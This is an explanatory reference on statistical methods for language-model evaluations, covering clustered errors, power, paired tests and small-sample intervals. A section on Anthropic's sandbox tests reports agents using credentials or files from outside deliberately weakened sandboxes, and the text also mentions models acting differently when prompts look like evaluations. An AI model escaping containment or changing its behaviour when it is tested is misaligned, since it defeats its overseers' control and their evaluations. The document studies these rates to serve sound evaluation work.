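Users are the natural clusters for most claims about personalization, including those that rely on PRISM, where one participant can supply several conversations. In tests of AI agents, the clusters are usually scenarios. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios with two variants each, and computes its intervals by resampling scenarios, keeping both variants of each together.

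The choice of unit is less obvious in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts, at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. With prompts as the unit, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response also matters because users receive individual responses, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it, since the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Kaur also argues that a tester who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different tester or a fresh random seed.

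Cases can belong to several groups at once. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, treats answers as dependent if they share a question, a family of similar questions, a template or a sample of the harmful content shown to the model. A group can also be part of a larger one that is easy to miss. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from only 100 original questions, each rewritten at two or three levels of difficulty. Qiu first split the pilot data from the test data by template, but found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test data at another level of difficulty. Qiu then repeated the analysis with the data split by original question.

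For benchmarks without source labels, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes grouping prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. It uses the number of groups as the effective sample size. This assumes that ρ is 1 within each group, so the result is a lower limit if the groups are right.

Some groups need no correction even though their scores differ. Qiu sorted MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and found an intraclass correlation of 0.40. When each simulated test used 12 combinations chosen at random, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, they contained it 99% of the time, because the choice of groups no longer added error.

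When two models answer the same prompts, differences between prompts largely cancel in a comparison between the models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected five answers from each of four models to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407 for estimating an overall rate. Widening the confidence interval for a comparison between the models by the same design effect would correct it in the wrong direction. The relevant correlation is that of the differences in score between models, and Miller gives a clustered standard error that uses these differences.

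### When there are too few clusters

A clustered standard error depends on an estimate of how much clusters differ, and that estimate is unreliable when there are only a few clusters. It is also too low on average, because the formula measures each cluster's distance from the sample average, which is calculated from those same clusters and so tends to be closer to them than the true average is. With a single cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of almost exactly zero.

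Guidance on the minimum number of clusters varies. Didenko and colleagues report a common threshold of about 50, from work by the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller, and note that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) considers fewer than about 20 clusters risky and recommends checking results with corrections designed for small numbers of clusters.

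Alignment studies often fall in this range. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Its pilot ran 840 trials per model on only 20 items. A clustered analysis compared how this framing affected refusals in two versions of a model. The difference had a p-value of 0.050, which is weak evidence when false positives are more common than the test assumes. The clustered analysis is a secondary check in the pilot and is planned as the main analysis only with at least 480 items.

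One of the corrections is the wild cluster bootstrap. It assumes that there is no effect, randomly flips the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together, and counts how often the resulting data show an effect as strong as the real one. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applied it to a result from 22 tasks, and the p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018. That is still well below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a similar correction might push a borderline result above it. With five clusters, though, there are only 32 possible patterns of signs, and since each pattern and its mirror image give equally strong results, the p-value can't fall below 1/16.

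Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated clustered evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that clustered standard errors produced confidence intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the stated coverage throughout. That model had an advantage it might not have on real data, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that it assumed.

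Qiu found the same weakness in the cluster bootstrap on real results. With ten maths templates, 85% of its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score. With two SWE-bench repositories, 53% did, and with one, none did, because resampling a single repository gives the same 40 tasks every time.

### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

Qiu proposes estimating ρ from data outside the evaluation, such as a pilot study or the published results of earlier systems, and then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten problems from each of ten maths templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. A pilot on 15 other questions gave a ρ of 0.74, which raises the standard error to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2.

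This correction raised coverage on the concentrated maths tests to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, estimating ρ from ten earlier submissions gave coverage of 94% or 95%, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Three submissions worked nearly as well. A dedicated maths pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself, so it is worth running only if the team will use the estimate repeatedly.

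The borrowed value of ρ has to suit the new system. Across SWE-bench submissions, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so the design effect for 20 tasks from each of two repositories could be between 1.1 and 2.4. Qiu's correction is accurate for a typical submission but can be wrong for an unusual one. The maths results come from a single model, so they do not show that its ρ would work for another. A team can start with the borrowed value and re-estimate ρ from its own results if those cover enough sources.

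The correction failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The corrected intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot's estimates of ρ were unstable for this measure, ranging from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions it included. A larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to only 88% and 82%. Qiu suspects that the simple formula may also leave out features of the sampling that matter more for pass@16, but could not separate this from the effect of the unstable estimates. Qiu advises teams to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

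## How small a difference can an evaluation detect?

With 400 independent test cases, researchers can reliably detect a win rate that differs from 50% by about 7 percentage points. With 80 cases, the difference has to be about 16 points. Researchers can detect smaller differences by running two methods on the same cases, and how much smaller depends on how often exactly one method succeeds.

### Power and the sample-size formula

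A significance test can go wrong in two ways. It can indicate a difference between methods that are equally good. The *false-positive rate*, which researchers usually set at 5%, is how often this happens. A test can also miss a real difference. *Statistical power* is the chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, and the *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference the test would detect at a stated power. By convention that power is 80%, so the test still misses a difference of exactly this size one time in five.

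The required sample size follows from these two rates. Suppose that the estimated difference has a standard error SE and follows a normal distribution. If the true difference is zero, the estimate falls more than 1.96 SE from zero 5% of the time, so 1.96 SE is the threshold for significance. If the true difference is δ, the estimates centre on δ instead. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre, so the test has 80% power when δ is 0.84 SE above the threshold:

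minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

The standard error is σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of one observation. Solving for n gives the sample-size formula:

n = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

As with the margin of error, halving the detectable difference takes four times as many cases. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and takes about a third more cases.

In a head-to-head comparison with a true win rate near 50%, σ² is 0.25 and the minimum detectable difference is 1.40/√n. The table also gives the threshold for significance, 0.98/√n:

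| Independent cases | Smallest observed departure from 50% that is significant | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11.0 points | 15.7 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 805 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 3,000 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |

These figures apply to independent cases, so a team with clustered data must first divide its number of cases by the design effect. In the earlier hypothetical evaluation, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 reduced the effective sample size from 400 cases to 211, which raises the minimum detectable difference from 7.0 to 9.6 points.

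The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. An observed gap can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable difference. With 400 cases, a win rate of 56% is significant, although it is only 6 points above 50% and the minimum detectable difference is 7. Sabr Research's tutorial *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* is therefore too strict in treating any reported gap below the minimum detectable difference as noise. The minimum detectable difference helps a team decide whether a test is worth running, but the confidence interval is better for interpreting the results.

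TASTE, the benchmark of research judgement, is too small to reliably distinguish its own best result from chance. Detecting a true accuracy of 60% takes about 196 independent pairs, and TASTE has 92. A model with that accuracy would score significantly above chance in slightly fewer than half of tests of this size.

### Comparing two separate scores

Comparing two methods' scores is less precise than comparing one score with a fixed value, because both scores contain sampling error. If each method is tested on its own independent cases, the variances add, and σ² in the formula becomes p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). Near 50% accuracy this is about 0.5, so detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,570 cases per method.

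In a tutorial, Sabr Research applied a slightly more exact version of this formula to well-known benchmarks, assuming accuracy near 50%. The minimum detectable difference was 15.2 points for HumanEval's 164 programming problems, 8.8 for SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and 1.7 for MMLU's 14,042 general knowledge questions. Scores vary less at high accuracy, but distinguishing 85% from 87% still takes 4,724 questions per model. Sabr Research also simulated 40,000 tests of that size, and 80.2% of them detected the difference, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

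### Comparing two methods on the same cases

Researchers usually run both methods on the same test set, which allows a *paired comparison*, where they subtract one method's score from the other's on each case and analyze the differences. Some cases are hard for both methods and others are easy for both, and the subtraction removes this shared variation.

Suppose that each answer is either right or wrong. The difference on a case is +1 if only method A is right, −1 if only method B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the number of cases that only A gets right and b the number that only B gets right, out of n. The difference in accuracy is then δ = (a − b)/n, and the *discordance rate*, the share of cases on which exactly one method is right, is d = (a + b)/n. The squared difference is 1 on every discordant case and 0 on every other, so it averages d. Subtracting the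 square of the average difference gives the variance:

standard error of the paired difference = √( (d − δ²) / n )

When δ is small, δ² is much smaller than d, and the sample-size formula becomes approximately:

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

Two methods with accuracies near 50% and unrelated errors would be discordant on half the cases. The variance would then be about 0.5, the same as for separate test sets, and pairing would gain nothing. Methods that succeed and fail on similar cases have a lower discordance rate:

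| Discordance rate | Shared cases needed to detect 5 points | Minimum detectable difference with 400 shared cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,570 | 9.9 points |
| 30% | about 940 | 7.7 points |
| 20% | about 630 | 6.3 points |
| 10% | about 310 | 4.4 points |

At a discordance rate of 20%, the team needs 630 shared cases, or 1,260 answers in all. Separate test sets would take 3,140 answers. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free", since even unrelated models tend to miss the same questions. Many alignment papers compare two versions of one model, which should usually agree more than unrelated models do.

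The same approach applies when a paper reports each method's win rate against a common baseline, as on AlpacaEval 2. With 805 prompts and win rates near 50%, the minimum detectable difference between two methods is 7.0 points if their verdicts are unrelated. It falls to 4.4 points if their verdicts differ on 20% of the prompts. A head-to-head comparison of the two methods is already paired, because each prompt produces a single verdict.

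Miller recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a difference of 3 points. The example makes an arithmetic error by using a variance of 1/9 for the paired differences. Its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough.

The example also assumes that researchers know each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly, but most evaluations of written responses record only whether an answer was right. With one answer per question and the example's other assumptions, the discordance rate would be about 42%, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,600 questions. With 1,000 questions, the minimum detectable difference would be 5.7 points. The recommendation is therefore too low for many of the evaluations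 that might follow it.

### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant cases. If the methods are equally good, each discordant case is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The number favouring A then has an average of (a + b)/2 and a variance of (a + b)/4. Measuring how far a lies from that average, in standard deviations, gives:

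z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

With few discordant cases, the exact coin-toss probabilities are more reliable than this approximation. Five discordant cases can never give a significant result, since even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) automatically uses the exact probabilities when there are fewer than 25 discordant cases. For graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, it offers a paired permutation test. The test randomly flips the signs of the case-by-case differences many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

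### When confidence intervals overlap

Readers often judge a comparison by checking whether the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. This can hide a real difference. In a hypothetical test on 400 shared prompts, method A is right on 240 (60%) and method B on 216 (54%):

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 190 | 50 |
| A wrong | 26 | 134 |

Of the 76 discordant prompts, 50 favour A, which gives a z of 2.75 and a p-value below 0.01. The 95% interval for the paired difference runs from 1.8 to 10.2 points in A's favour. The separate 95% intervals for A (55.2% to 64.8%) and B (49.1% to 58.9%) overlap by almost 4 points, so a reader who compared only those might miss the difference.

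The overlap rule is too strict even for separate test sets. Two intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors, but a difference is significant at only 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. If the standard errors are equal, the overlap rule requires a difference about 41% larger than necessary. In the example, an unpaired test would give a p-value of 0.09, so the difference is significant only because the test is paired.

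A reader can't reconstruct this table from the two accuracies. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired standard error and the correlation between the two methods' scores. With that correlation, written r, anyone can convert the separate standard errors into the paired one:

paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

In the example r is 0.62, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 3.5 points to 2.2.

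### Anthropic's sandbox rates

Anthropic tests its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to limit the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach, and records how often the models use credentials or files from outside. In November 2026 the rate was 39% for an older model, Mythos 5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is easy to detect, but the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is almost impossible to detect.

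Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, puts the evaluation at more than 1,800 scenarios and adds a rate of 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. The formula for separate samples gives the number of independent scenarios that each comparison would need at 80% power, if the observed rates were the true ones:

| Comparison with Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) | Difference | Scenarios needed per model |
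|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (3.3%) | 0.2 points | about 120,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (5.1%) | 2.0 points | about 1,500 |
| Mythos 5 (39%) | 35.9 points | about 20 |

The last figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor when the expected number of failures is below one. But the evaluation clearly had enough scenarios to detect the improvement since Mythos 5, even if those scenarios overlapped heavily.

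Faisal does not specify whether every model ran all the scenarios. If each ran 1,800, Mythos 5.2 used outside material in about 56 of them and Opus 5.5 in about 59. Treating the scenarios as independent and the samples as separate, the 95% interval for the difference puts Opus 5.5's true rate between 0.9 points below and 1.3 points above Mythos 5.2's, so the observed gap of 0.2 points is too small to justify ranking the two models. A paired comparison would help, but if about half of each model's failures were on the same scenarios, the discordance rate would be about 3%, and detecting the difference would still take about 59,000 scenarios.

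Under the same assumptions, the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 is significant (p = 0.002). It would stop being significant if clustering inflated the variance by a factor of more than 2.4, which could easily happen. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a related Anthropic test. Faisal reports that this test has over 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, or about 65 per sandbox. With that many scenarios per sandbox, an intraclass correlation of only 0.02 produces a design effect of 2.3.

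Siren gives every model the same scenarios, so its results suit paired comparisons. According to Faisal, the newest models misused outside material in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The gap between the best and worst of the newest models is about 17 scenarios. If most of those came from two or three sandboxes, the gap might reflect those sandboxes more than general differences between the models.

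### Earlier warnings and newer tools

Dallas Card and colleagues argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that language-processing research had largely ignored statistical power and that underpowered comparisons were common. In one of their examples, which Sabr Research recounts, a typical machine-translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one point on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. That is slightly below the usual standard of 80%.

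Later work has made the calculation easier. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) introduced sk-power in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*. This Python library simulates an evaluation and estimates its minimum detectable difference. They still describe many evaluations in the field as underpowered and warn that this leads to overstated claims of improvement. The evalci library also calculates power and can account for some questions being hard for both models.

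Even with a large test set, some differences between models may not be statistically significant. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models from 2024 or earlier on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for the 36 possible comparisons among the nine models. Each would be significant as a single unpaired comparison. Only overall accuracies were public, so the reanalysis had to treat the scores as unpaired. A paired test using each model's answers might well have separated some of the three pairs.

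### Why weak tests exaggerate differences

Low power also makes detected differences look too large. To be significant, an estimate has to exceed a threshold, and in a small test that threshold can be well above the true difference. When it is, only overestimates reach significance. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M error, where M stands for magnitude.

Suppose that a new method has a true win rate of 52%, a 2-point advantage, and that a team tests it on 400 independent prompts. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the observed win rate must be at least 54.9% to be significant. Any significant win will therefore make the advantage look at least 2.4 times as large as it is. The normal approximation gives the typical exaggeration for tests of different sizes:

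| Independent cases | Chance of a significant win for the new method | Average advantage observed in those wins |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 13.3 points |
| 400 | 12% | 6.1 points |
| 805 | 20% | 4.4 points |
| 3,000 | 59% | 2.6 points |
| 4,900 | 80% | 2.3 points |

With 80 cases, about one in six significant results would also point the wrong way and favour the worse method.

If twenty teams each tested such a method on 400 prompts, two or three would probably find a significant improvement, with an average win rate of about 56%. If only those teams published, readers would see consistent evidence of a 6-point gain, even though every team's calculations were correct. The exaggeration comes from selecting results by their significance, and it would disappear from the average if all twenty teams published.

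This also affects replication. A team that believed the 6-point figure would calculate that it needed about 545 prompts. Because the true advantage is 2 points, a test of that size would have only about 15% power. The replication would probably fail, and the team could wrongly conclude that there was no improvement. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter in practice than on the difference in a published paper.

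### How to show that two methods are equally good

A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal. If a method wins 53% of 400 independent comparisons, the p-value is 0.23 and the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 48.1% to 57.9%, so it could be slightly worse than its rival or substantially better. If its true win rate were 54%, a test of this size would miss the difference about 64% of the time. Small tests usually find no significant difference between two reasonable methods, so a team that wants to claim its cheaper method is just as good has an incentive to use few cases.

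An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that any difference is too small to matter. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin M, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. The test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least M in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule out both possibilities. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, which is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −M and +M. Drug regulators use the same approach to compare generic medicines with the originals.

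For the method that won 53% of its comparisons, the 90% interval runs from 48.9% to 57.1%. The interval includes 50%, so the team can't claim a difference. Equivalence with a margin of 5 points would require the whole interval to lie between 45% and 55%, so the team can't claim that either without more data.

The required sample size has a similar derivation to the earlier one. The estimate must be within M − 1.645 SE of zero. If the methods really are equal, this happens 80% of the time when M − 1.645 SE is 1.28 SE, because 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre. Therefore:

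n = 8.56 × σ² / M²

For a win rate, a margin of 5 points requires about 860 independent cases, and a margin of 2 points requires about 5,400. With 400 cases, the smallest margin a team could plan for at 80% power is 7.3 points.

Two models can have a statistically significant difference in scores and still be equivalent in practice. In the MMLU data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-4o, with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 1.4 points when treated as a single unpaired comparison. The interval excludes zero, but it also lies well within a margin of 2 points. If a 2-point difference is too small to matter to a user, the models are equivalent for that user.

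An equivalence margin is harder to choose when failures are rare. If each model in Anthropic's sandbox evaluation ran 1,800 independent scenarios, the 90% interval for Opus 5.5's rate minus Mythos 5.2's runs from −0.8 to 1.2 points. The models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1 point. When the rates are near 3%, however, a 2-point margin would allow one model to fail well over 1.5 times as often as the other. If both true rates were 3.2%, showing equivalence within 1 point would take about 5,300 independent scenarios per model, and within half a point about 21,000.

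A developer who only needs to show that an update is no less safe can run one of the two one-sided tests, which is called a non-inferiority test. The test must rule out an increase in the failure rate larger than the margin, but a decrease of any size is acceptable.

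## Which confidence intervals hold up with few cases or no observed failures?

For a score based on fewer than about a hundred right-or-wrong cases, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval are reliable, while the usual normal interval and the bootstrap are often too narrow. The same is true of much larger tests when the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a safety test has no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

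### Why the normal interval fails

The basic interval, the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on two approximations. It treats scores as normally distributed, although a test of 30 cases has only 31 possible scores, and a very good model's scores cluster near the 100% limit. It also calculates the standard error from the observed score instead of the unknown true rate, so near 100%, a lucky sample makes the score too high and the standard error too small.

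If a model gets 29 of 30 cases right, it scores 96.7%. The standard error is √(0.967 × 0.033 / 30), or 3.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%, although no score can exceed 100%. If the model gets all 30 right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, although 30 correct answers can't prove that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a maths competition with 15.

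A model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 30 out of 30 about 21% of the time, and each of those perfect scores produces an interval that excludes 95%.

### The Wilson and Beta-Binomial intervals

The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It includes every possible true rate p for which the observed score would be unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors of p, and it calculates the standard error from p itself. For x successes in n cases, the limits of the interval are the solutions of a quadratic equation:

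(x/n − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / n, where z = 1.96

Solving for p gives:

Wilson interval = ( x + z²/2 ± z√( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 ) ) / (n + z²)

For 29 out of 30, the interval is (30.92 ± 1.96 × 1.388) / 33.84, or 83.3% to 99.4%. Its centre is 91.4%, which is lower than the observed score of 96.7%. Because z² is about 4, the centre is close to what the score would be with two more successes and two more failures.

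The Bayesian alternative, here called the Beta-Binomial method, starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is known about p before the test. A uniform prior makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After x successes and n − x failures, the updated distribution is:

p ~ Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution. For 29 out of 30, the distribution is Beta(30, 2), so the interval is 83.3% to 99.2%. Strictly, this is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing p if the prior is right. Researchers can still check how often such intervals contain the true value over repeated samples, as they would for a confidence interval.

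A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees that at least 95% of intervals contain the true value, a share called *coverage*, but the intervals are wider as a result. The table compares the methods, and its last column gives their exact coverage, calculated for this reference, in tests of 30 cases when the true accuracy is 95%.

| Method | 29 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right | Coverage at a true accuracy of 95% |
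|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.2% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% | 78% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 90.0% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 78% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% | 88.6% to 100% | 94% |
| Beta-Binomial | 83.3% to 99.2% | 88.8% to 99.9% | 94% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 82.8% to 99.9% | 88.4% to 100% | 98% |

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in simulations with 10 to 250 cases and true rates from 50% to 95%. At high rates and with fewer than 50 cases, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Coverage also dropped sharply at particular sample sizes, so adding a few cases could lower it.

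### What the bootstrap repairs

When cases are independent, the bootstrap resamples single cases instead of whole clusters. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, uses the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. This interval never goes above 100%, and it works for measures with no simple standard error formula, such as the F1 score. F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

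The bootstrap resamples only the observed outcomes, so if all 30 answers are right, every resample is also perfect and the interval has zero width. Drawing more resamples doesn't help. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples and still found coverage well below the stated level in small tests.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested several kinds of bootstrap on simulated data and on random subsets of real benchmark results. Most produced intervals that were too narrow. For paired right-or-wrong data, none reached 95% coverage even with 100 cases. The smooth bootstrap reached 95% coverage for ratings and other graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases.

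Anglin proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. With 30 right answers out of 30, this widens the interval from 100%–100% to about 91%–100%. In Anglin's simulations, the adjusted interval's coverage was consistently at or above 95%. For F1, the adjustment adds one case to each of the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives). When 10% of cases were positive and samples had 30 to 100 cases, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage for F1, while the adjusted version was almost always at about 95%.

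### The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues

To measure the coverage of intervals for single scores, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random from 0% to 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), or 80,000 tests in all. They repeated the procedure with new random numbers to check that the results were stable.

With 100 cases, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The other figures in this table are exact calculations made for this reference under the same design:

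| Cases | Tests that score exactly 0% or 100% | Coverage of the normal interval | Coverage of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| 10 | 18% | 77% | 95% |
| 30 | 6% | 87% | 95% |
| 100 | 2% | 92.5% | 95% |

Most of the normal interval's shortfall comes from tests in which the answers were all correct or all incorrect. Even with 100 cases, those tests account for about three quarters of the shortfall.

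The Beta-Binomial interval's average coverage in this design is exactly 95% by construction, because the method's prior is the same distribution that generated the true accuracies. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried data that did not match the prior. When true accuracies clustered around 83%, for example, the Bayesian intervals were conservative (too wide) in small tests, but less so as the number of cases grew. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Beta-Binomial interval for a single score, and consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative. Arawjo's simulations also favoured Wilson for single right-or-wrong scores.

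Neither method applies directly to average ratings. For scores on a bounded scale, Arawjo recommends calculating a t interval after a logit transformation, which stretches out values near the ends of the scale.

### Comparisons between two methods

If models A and B answered separate test sets, or if a paper gives only their total scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand accuracies from each model's Beta distribution and subtracting B's from A's. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. The share of differences above zero estimates the probability that A is better, given the priors.

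They simulated two models answering the same cases, usually with positively correlated answers. The normal interval, the bootstrap and the other non-Bayesian methods they tried all had poor coverage in small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model whose three unknowns are the two accuracies and the correlation between answers. To fit it, they draw 10,000 combinations of the three from the prior and weight each by how well it predicts the observed counts of cases that both, one or neither of the tested models got right.

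Arawjo found that a simpler method, from the statisticians Douglas Bonett and Robert Price, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian method, which also deteriorated beyond about 125 cases. Bonett and Price add one case to each of the two discordant counts, then apply the normal formula for paired differences to the enlarged sample.

This correction can change a conclusion. Suppose two methods are tested on the same 30 cases, and there are four that only method A gets right and none that only method B gets right. The ordinary normal interval for A's lead runs from 1.2 to 25.5 points, so the difference is significant. But if the methods were equally accurate, four cases on which they differed would all favor the same method one time in eight. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −1.9 to 26.9 points, which includes zero. If the two methods agreed on all 30 cases,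 the ordinary interval would have no width, while the Bonett-Price interval would extend 8.7 points in each direction.

### Clustered cases and repeated runs

For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta distribution centred on the overall accuracy. The model jointly estimates the overall accuracy and how much accuracy varies between clusters.

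Anglin's simpler alternative is to use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula. When there are few clusters, Anglin also multiplies that size by (1.96/t)², where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, an interval closely related to Wilson's had 94.7% coverage with both adjustments and 93.0% with the effective sample size alone.

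Agents' results can also vary more from run to run than the binomial formulas allow. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found this excess variation between repeated evaluations, especially in tests of agents, and added a parameter to their model to capture it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that a model allowing extra variation fitted its agent results better than a binomial one. If all the cases in a run share the source of the extra variation, even a Wilson interval from a single run will be too narrow.

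### When the normal interval is good enough

Miller recommends the normal interval and regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for ordinary averages, because the average of "a large number of questions" is approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues agree that this interval works for benchmarks with thousands of examples, so they disagree with Miller less than the two papers' titles suggest.

In the range between them, the choice of interval usually matters little if the score is moderate. With 100 cases and a true accuracy of 50%, the normal interval's exact coverage is 94.3%. One of Miller's fictional examples is a score of about 84% on HumanEval's 164 problems, or about 137 correct answers. For 137 correct answers, the normal interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval from 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference of less than a percentage point at either end.

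When failure rates are very high or low, even Miller's suggested minimum of 1,000 questions is not always enough for the normal interval. If a model fails once in a thousand cases on average, a test of 1,000 independent cases finds no failures 37% of the time, and the interval's coverage is only 63%. If it fails once in a hundred, the test finds about ten failures and coverage is about 93%. The number of failures, or of successes when a model usually fails, is therefore a better guide to the interval's reliability than the number of cases.

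Bowyer and colleagues are right about tests with fewer than 100 cases and about rare outcomes in tests of any ordinary size. Miller's approach is adequate for moderate scores on several hundred cases or more. But as Bowyer and colleagues point out, it is hard to know in advance whether a test is large enough, and the better intervals are just as easy to calculate and perform no worse in large tests. These are good reasons to use the Wilson interval every time for a single right-or-wrong score.

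### When a safety test finds no failures

A result of zero failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

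upper 95% bound ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces discussion of the rule in medicine to 1975. It also describes the rule's use in drug regulation, where a trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect.

| Trials with no failures | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
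| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

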